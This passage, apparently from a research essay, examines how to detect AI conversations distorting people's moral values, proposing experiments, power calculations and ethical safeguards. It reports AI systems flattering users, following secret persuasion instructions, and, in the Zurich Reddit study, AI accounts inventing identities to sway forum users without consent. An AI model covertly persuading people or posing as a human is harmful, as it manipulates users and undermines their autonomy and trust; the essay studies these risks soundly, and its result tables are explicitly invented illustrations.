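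Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would destroy a forest. An AI could mislead this person about whether the land is forest. It could pressure them, without their noticing, into the view that economic needs should come first. Or it could draft a public comment for them that doesn't match what they think. Only the pressure distorts a value judgment.

A single conversation rarely reveals what someone's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgments, they checked whether users were handing moral questions over to the AI. They rated the potential as moderate if a user regularly asked the AI to decide what was right, and as severe if a user treated its moral judgment as superior to their own. Where the potential was at least moderate, they also looked for signs that distortion had occurred.

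| What the AI might distort | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

Severe cases were rare, and the risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. When people handed value judgments over to the AI, they nearly always asked for its verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and rarely argued with the answer. The AI often judged someone who wasn't there, for example by calling a partner toxic or manipulative.

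These classifications are approximate. On a test set of 50 conversations, the model's ratings were within one level of a human's 96% of the time but matched exactly only 74%. There are only four levels, and in many of the results, whether a conversation counts depends on whether it was rated mild or moderate.

Handing over a judgment need not be disempowering, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Sliwa's argument suggests that a woman whose partner has convinced her that everything is her fault may have good reason to trust an outsider's verdict over her own. If she relied on an AI for that verdict, the conversation could still receive a severe rating.

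#### Why the search found no distorted values

Claude may have distorted some people's values even though the cell in the table is empty. A conversation counted as an actual distortion only if the user adopted a moral view from the AI and later said, in the same conversation, that they rejected or regretted it because of the AI's influence. Someone who regretted it a week later and told a friend would not count.

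Bilal would not count either, because he likes his new values. The search in the earlier table could find only people who later disapprove. The more completely an AI had changed someone's standards, the less likely they would be to complain, so the definition excludes the cases that worry philosophers most. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people can lose themselves without noticing, as some do in relationships, and that the search would miss this.

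The classifier found no complaints that met the definition in 1.5 million conversations. If it recognised every such complaint, fewer than about two conversations per million contain one, but nobody knows how well it recognised them. The researchers checked their classifiers for beliefs and actions against a handful of real examples, but couldn't find any examples to check the one for value judgments.

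They nevertheless report how users rated conversations with actual value distortion, using a separate analysis of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The classifier presumably flagged some of these as actual value distortion, and those got fewer thumbs up than average. Lower ratings are to be expected, since the definition requires regret. Without confirmed examples, it is also unclear what the classifier had found.

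Users' ratings of conversations with potential distortion are more informative. Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, and the same was true for value judgments and actions. They may like being told that they are right or be grateful for a clear answer. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a reply that asked about their own values instead. Still, if companies train AI on such ratings, they may reward it for making people's moral judgments for them. On 360 invented prompts, Sharma and colleagues found that one of the models Anthropic uses to score replies during training neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers.

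#### Whether a transcript can show inauthenticity

Whether a judgment is authentic depends on how it relates to the rest of a person's values, and most of those never come up in a chat. Two users could both write "you're right, I owe him nothing", one with relief after years of doubt and the other because the AI had worn him down.

Even explicit regret is ambiguous. Someone who writes "you convinced me, but that's not who I am" may have recovered their own view, or may be giving up a view they had honestly reached because their family was horrified by it. Sharma and colleagues count the statement as evidence of distortion because they treat the user's latest judgment as the authentic one.

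A transcript can reveal whether the AI flattered the user, made false claims or refused to discuss the other side. If Christman or Susser and colleagues are right, this evidence matters even when the user is happy with the result. But establishing that flattery caused the change would take a randomised experiment. To understand the change from the user's perspective, researchers would need to measure the user's values beforehand and talk to them afterwards.

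### Can the person explain and extend the reason?

Hills's list of abilities suggests a test for someone like Clara. Suppose the AI told her to keep a promise because the other person was counting on her. A researcher could ask her to explain this reason in her own words, without the chat in front of her, and then to judge new cases. In one, a neighbour has arranged his week around her offer to drive him to hospital. In another, he has found a different lift and forgotten her offer. If she understands the reason, she should see that it applies in the first case and hardly at all in the second. The researcher could also give her a verdict on a new case and ask her what might explain it.

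Hills requires the explanation to be correct, but researchers can't mark answers as correct without first settling the moral question. They can still check whether Clara's explanations and verdicts are consistent. They should also give the test to people who reached the same verdict without AI. Many of Haidt's participants couldn't explain their own moral convictions, so if Clara does badly, she may be doing no worse than people who didn't use AI.

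The test could also wrongly fail people who do understand. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that Hills's account is too narrow, partly because it leaves out what people learn from their own experience. Someone whose father never turned up when he said he would may know what is wrong with breaking a promise but explain it badly.

Other people will pass the test when they shouldn't, because it shows whether someone grasps a reason but not how that reason came to matter to them. Beth, for example, could give a brilliant lecture on why philosophy matters more than anything else.

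### Does the view survive learning about the influence?

Christman's account suggests telling people how the AI influenced them and asking for their view again. Beth might be appalled to learn what her dean had done. If Bilal changes his mind after reading that his AI had instructions to flatter him and leave out his uncle's side, his earlier view probably depended on not knowing about those instructions.

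Researchers would need a comparison group to measure the effect of learning that an AI had secret instructions. Suppose an AI has moved people's verdicts by 10 points. Half of the people then learn that it was secretly instructed to argue for the side it took, and the other half learn something harmless, such as which company made it. If 4 points of the change remain in the first group and 9 in the second, learning about the instructions removed about 5 points. This test would take little extra work, because researchers who deceive participants normally have to tell them so at the end and could ask for one more rating afterwards.

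The disclosure has to describe the influence that mattered. Rahman and colleagues' participants already knew they had talked to an AI, so they would need to be told that people who had such conversations gave more weight to success afterwards.

A view may not be the person's own even if they keep it after learning how the AI influenced them. Most participants in the first ChatGPT trolley experiment thought they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and people who believe this will see nothing to correct. Warnings about biased AI have often failed to reduce its influence. Bilal may even be grateful for what the AI did after reading a full account of it, if it changed his standards thoroughly enough.

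People can also abandon a good view for a bad reason. Farah might be so angry to learn that a company had told its AI to make users more assertive that she goes back to obeying her uncle, even though the question the AI asked her was fair regardless of the company's motive. To see how much of the reversal comes from anger, researchers could remind some participants of the AI's arguments after the disclosure and ask them to judge those arguments on their merits. If participants then return to the view they had adopted, the arguments can probably support it without the AI's help.

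### Would the same AI have convinced them of the opposite?

Sliwa's example of the controversial question suggests another test. If Clara would have kept her promise if the AI had recommended that instead, her verdict reflects the AI's recommendation more than her own judgment.

Asking the AI to argue the other side afterwards wouldn't settle this, because Clara would already have heard the first argument. But researchers can estimate how many people would have followed the AI either way by randomly assigning which argument each person hears. In the later experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 70% of people approved of pushing the stranger off the bridge after ChatGPT argued for it, and 27% approved after it argued against it. If the groups were comparable, at most 27% of people would have approved in both cases. So at least 70 − 27 = 43% would have followed ChatGPT either way, approving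 after the argument for pushing and disapproving after the argument against it.

The 43% may include people who had a view of their own. On a difficult question, a reasonable person who hears a good argument for only one side should move towards that side, whichever it is. A juror's verdict, for example, might depend on whether they heard only the prosecution or only the defence. But when the researchers removed ChatGPT's arguments and left only its recommendation, the same calculation gives 77 − 23 = 54%, even though those people were given little or no argument to persuade them.

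A fairer version of the test would let everyone hear the AI argue both sides, in random order, before they give a final verdict. If people mostly weigh the reasons, their verdicts should depend little on which side came first or which one the AI says it favours. If the verdicts follow the AI's stated preference, people are probably deferring to it.

Passing this test doesn't guarantee independence either, because some manipulation works in only one direction. Suppose Bilal already had a grudge against his uncle, and the AI found it and made it stronger. No argument for loyalty would have moved him that week, so he would have sold the laptop online whichever side the AI took, and his verdict would be classed as his own under the test.

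## A study design that tests for all the changes at once

Most of the checks described so far fit into a single experiment on the laptop case. A week before the main session, participants give a first verdict and fill in a value questionnaire. This records where each person started, and the week's gap makes it harder for them to repeat their answers from memory.

Chance then decides which of five conversations each person has with an AI.

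| Group | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| For the promise | Argues for selling to the uncle, without adding facts to the case |
| Against the promise | Argues for selling online, and mentions that a local shop sells the same model refurbished for $200 |
| Recommendation only | Advises selling online but gives no reasons |
| Facts only | Mentions the refurbished laptops but recommends nothing |
| Unrelated | Chats about pets |

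The argument against the promise includes both the recommendation and the fact, so researchers can see how much each affects people without the rest of the argument. Comparing the first two groups controls for the time people spend thinking about the laptop.

Researchers need to test the instructions first, because an AI may not argue as told. When Velez and colleagues simulated 60 exchanges with each of their two models, one argued its assigned side in 45 and the other in 53. With their first draft of the secret instructions, the AI also raised basic income in 8 of 40 conversations when told to support it, but in only 2 of 40 when told to oppose it. Such an imbalance can make one side seem more persuasive just because people hear it more often.

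### The measures, in order

1. **Verdict.** Participants place a slider between 0 (sell to the uncle) and 100 (sell online). Just before, half of each group read that the researchers expect most people to favour the uncle, and the other half that they expect most to favour the online buyer.
2. **Factual beliefs.** Participants say how easily the uncle could replace the laptop and how upset he would be.
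3. **New cases with stated facts.** In one, the seller has promised a bicycle to a colleague, and the text states what the colleague would lose.
4. **Value questionnaire.** Participants rate portraits they have not seen before.
5. **Written justification.** They explain their laptop verdict without the chat in front of them.
6. **Follow-up.** Two weeks later, they judge more new cases and rate a third set of portraits. Nobody mentions the laptop.

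Participants give their verdict first because answering the other questions could affect it. They justify it late in the study because explaining a view can change it. With this order, a temporary shift in priorities may fade before people reach the questionnaire, as one had by the next task in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues. A randomly chosen quarter of each group should therefore fill in the questionnaire straight after giving their verdict.

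### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Laptop verdict | Do factual beliefs account for it? | New cases and questionnaire | Justification | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Follows the AI, unless the researchers seem to want the opposite | No | No change, or one that also depends on what the researchers seem to want | May repeat the AI's reasons | No change |
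| New facts | Facts alone move it as far as the full argument | Yes | No change | Mentions the facts | No change |
| Deference | The bare recommendation moves it as far as the full argument | No | No change | Cites the AI, or reasons it never gave | No change |
| Changed value priorities | The full argument moves it furthest | No | Both shift | Appeals to the values that gained weight | Both are still shifted |
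| Passing shift in what comes to mind | The full argument moves it furthest | No | Both shift | Appeals to the same values | No change |
| Borrowed justification | No change | No | No change | Repeats the AI's reasons | No change |

These are pure cases, and a real conversation may combine several of them. A lasting change in priorities and a temporary one look the same until the follow-up. Compliance and deference can look the same throughout the study, but compliance should depend on what people think the researchers expect.

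### A clear result

Suppose 400 people per group complete every measure, and ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. The margin of error for each difference from the unrelated-chat group is then about 3.5 points for ratings, 0.14 standard deviations for the questionnaire, and at most 7 percentage points for shares of people. In these invented results, positive numbers mean a shift towards selling online or towards personal gain.

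| Difference from the unrelated chat | For the promise | Against the promise | Recommendation only | Facts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop verdict (points) | −1 | 11 | 2 | 10 |
| Thinks the uncle can easily replace it (percentage points) | 0 | 41 | 3 | 43 |
| New cases (points) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Value questionnaire (standard deviations) | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mentions the refurbished laptops (percentage points) | 0 | 28 | 1 | 26 |
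| New cases after two weeks (points) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The fact about the refurbished laptops is enough to explain this result. The fact alone changed verdicts almost as much as the full argument containing it, and the groups agreed once the new cases stated the facts. Compliance is an unlikely explanation if the argument against the promise still moved people by 10 points when they thought the researchers expected the opposite.

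The researchers could report that the AI changed verdicts mainly by changing a factual belief, but not that it had no effect on values, because the results from the new cases are consistent with an effect of up to 4.5 points.

### An ambiguous result

| Difference from the unrelated chat | For the promise | Against the promise | Recommendation only | Facts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop verdict (points) | −5 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
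| Thinks the uncle can easily replace it (percentage points) | 1 | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| New cases (points) | −1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Value questionnaire (standard deviations) | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Mentions what the money could buy (percentage points) | −3 | 22 | 4 | 1 |
| New cases after two weeks (points) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Here the AI moved verdicts in both directions. The fact does not explain these shifts, because people in the facts-only group believed the fact but hardly changed their verdicts.

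Little else is certain. The bare recommendation moved people 6 points and the full argument moved them 9. The margin of error on that 3-point difference is 3.5 points, so it doesn't show whether the reasons added anything. The 3-point change on new cases and the 0.12 change on the questionnaire could both be due to chance, or both could reflect a small shift in priorities. The fall from 3 points to 2 over two weeks doesn't show whether such a shift was fading.

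The study could easily have missed a change in values, so the researchers shouldn't conclude that the AI changed verdicts but not values, even though only the change in verdicts is statistically significant. They can say that much of the change was specific to the laptop. If people's ratings of the laptop and of the new cases correlate at 0.5, the gap between 9 and 3 also has a margin of error of about 3.5, so it is probably real.

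### How many people the study needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d standard deviations between two groups, with a two-sided test at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need about:

n per group ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². A result must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to pass the threshold, and the extra 0.84 gives the 80% chance of passing it. The 2 is there because both groups' averages are uncertain.

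For d = 0.4, this gives 15.7 / 0.16 = 98, or about 100 people per group. For d = 0.2, it gives 15.7 / 0.04 = 393, because halving the effect size quadruples the number of people needed. The 3-point effect on new cases in the ambiguous result is 0.12 standard deviations, so a study would need about 1,090 people per group to detect it reliably.

Researchers need fewer participants if they have earlier ratings from the same people. If first and later ratings correlate at r, they can multiply the required sample by 1 − r², which roughly halves it when r is 0.7. In an experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations. By the simple formula, detecting an effect that small would take about 13,600 people per group. They had 2,566 in total, but had measured opinions up to six times beforehand. Without those measurements, the same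 precision would have taken roughly four times as many people. Even with those measurements, the 95% confidence interval only just reached zero.

Comparing two effects takes twice as many people per group. Suppose researchers want to know whether the argument against the promise has less effect on people who think the researchers expect the opposite. They have to compare two differences:

(argument − unrelated chat, with one expectation) − (argument − unrelated chat, with the other)

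This involves four uncertain averages instead of two, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4:

n per group ≈ 31.4 / d²

Detecting a gap of 0.2 between the two effects requires 785 people in each of the four groups. Each conversation has two of these groups, one for each expectation, so it requires 1,570 people. With 400 people per conversation, the study can detect compliance only if compliance explains a large part of the effect.

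The number doesn't double when both effects use the same comparison group. The effect of the argument minus the effect of the recommendation is the argument group's average minus the recommendation group's, because the average of the unrelated-chat group cancels out.

### What commonly goes wrong

**Dropout.** People who dislike the AI's argument may not come back. Suppose half of a group move 10 points and half don't move, so the average effect is 5 points. If half of the unmoved people skip the follow-up, the average among those who remain is 6.7. Researchers should report how many people left each group and whether the groups lost different kinds of people. In their experiment, Velez and colleagues found no sign of such a difference, and about 81% of each group answered the final survey. At that rate, the laptop study would have to recruit about 480 people per group, or 2,400 in all, to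 keep 390 per group.

Six measures, each with four comparisons to the unrelated chat, make 24 tests. If the AI had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. Researchers should name the few most important comparisons in advance and correct the rest for multiple testing. With 24 p-values, the Holm method compares the smallest with 0.05/24, the next smallest with 0.05/23, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

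**Questions that prompt reflection.** Rahman and colleagues note that asking people about their values can change those values. Random assignment doesn't fully solve this, because a question about loyalty may affect someone who has just heard an argument against loyalty more than someone who has been chatting about pets. Researchers could detect this problem by leaving out the first questionnaire for a random part of each group.

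**Changes during the study.** A company may update its model halfway through a study. If the researchers ran one group in June and another in July, they could mistake the update's effect for the argument's. They should run all groups at the same time, record the model version and, where they can, keep it the same throughout. Velez and colleagues kept their secret instructions unchanged, but midway they added news stories and suggested topics to their platform because only a third of the people they wanted to persuade had encountered the subject. They made these changes for every group and reported them. They also cancelled a second follow-up because the first effect was so small, so they can't say how long either kind of persuasion lasted.

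### The ethics of trying to change people's values

The laptop study might make some participants less loyal. AI persuasion can also affect what people do. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

An experiment on Reddit shows how such research can go wrong. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, but the researchers told one of the models that the users had given informed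 consent, according to the study plan quoted in Munger's *do not worry about ethical implications*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed an identity or personal experience.

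The researchers argued that the topic was important, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked every comment for harm. The university called the risks minimal but formally warned the lead researcher. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university's ethics committee had described the project as "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and follow Reddit's rules. The team later apologised and decided not to publish.

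Researchers need consent even when the risk is low. The bioethicist Samia Hurst points out in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that study participants are doing researchers a service and should know about even small risks. Secrecy also may not have been necessary. In the experiments on moral advice, naming an AI as the source usually made little difference, and warnings about biased AI often failed to reduce its influence. Velez and colleagues tested covert persuasion after telling participants that they might encounter persuasive information. This notice may have made people more guarded, but it gave them the chance to refuse.

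The Reddit experiment would also have revealed little about what changed. The team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), counts "deltas", which users award to comments that change their view. Personalised AI comments earned a delta 18% of the time, compared with 3% for human comments. But in one example from the summary, a user awards a delta to a comment for raising factors the user had "previously ignored". That user could have reached a new verdict, learned a new fact or just understood the other side better. Some users may also have believed a life story the AI invented, in which case the AI changed a factual belief by lying. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, after discarding posts that users had since deleted. If users were more likely to delete a post when the reply annoyed them, the success rate is too high.

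#### What debriefing can undo

Debriefing means telling participants at the end of a study how the researchers deceived them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes a study in which an AI had a hidden incentive. The researchers obtained consent and ethical approval, avoided high-stakes topics, and revealed the incentive when they debriefed participants.

Debriefing works best on false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had an AI argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The AI's arguments raised participants' belief in the theories, and later corrections reversed the effect.

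A changed value has no such correction. Bilal may keep his new outlook after learning what the AI did, and arguing him back into his old loyalty would be a second attempt to change his values. Showing every participant the best arguments on both sides would be fairer.

Debriefing can't undo what people have already done, such as breaking a promise to a colleague. It also can't reach everyone when a study takes place in public. On Reddit, the moderators told the community about the study on April 26, 2025, up to five months after the conversations, and people who had only read the comments may never have found out. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether users would still trust that they were talking to people.

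The laptop study has a smaller version of this problem. A full explanation after the chat would spoil the follow-up, so participants would have to wait two weeks for it. The researchers should therefore warn participants in the consent form that the AI may argue for one side and may affect how they think about moral questions. The researchers should also send the explanation to everyone on a fixed date, including those who dropped out, since some may have left because the conversation upset them.
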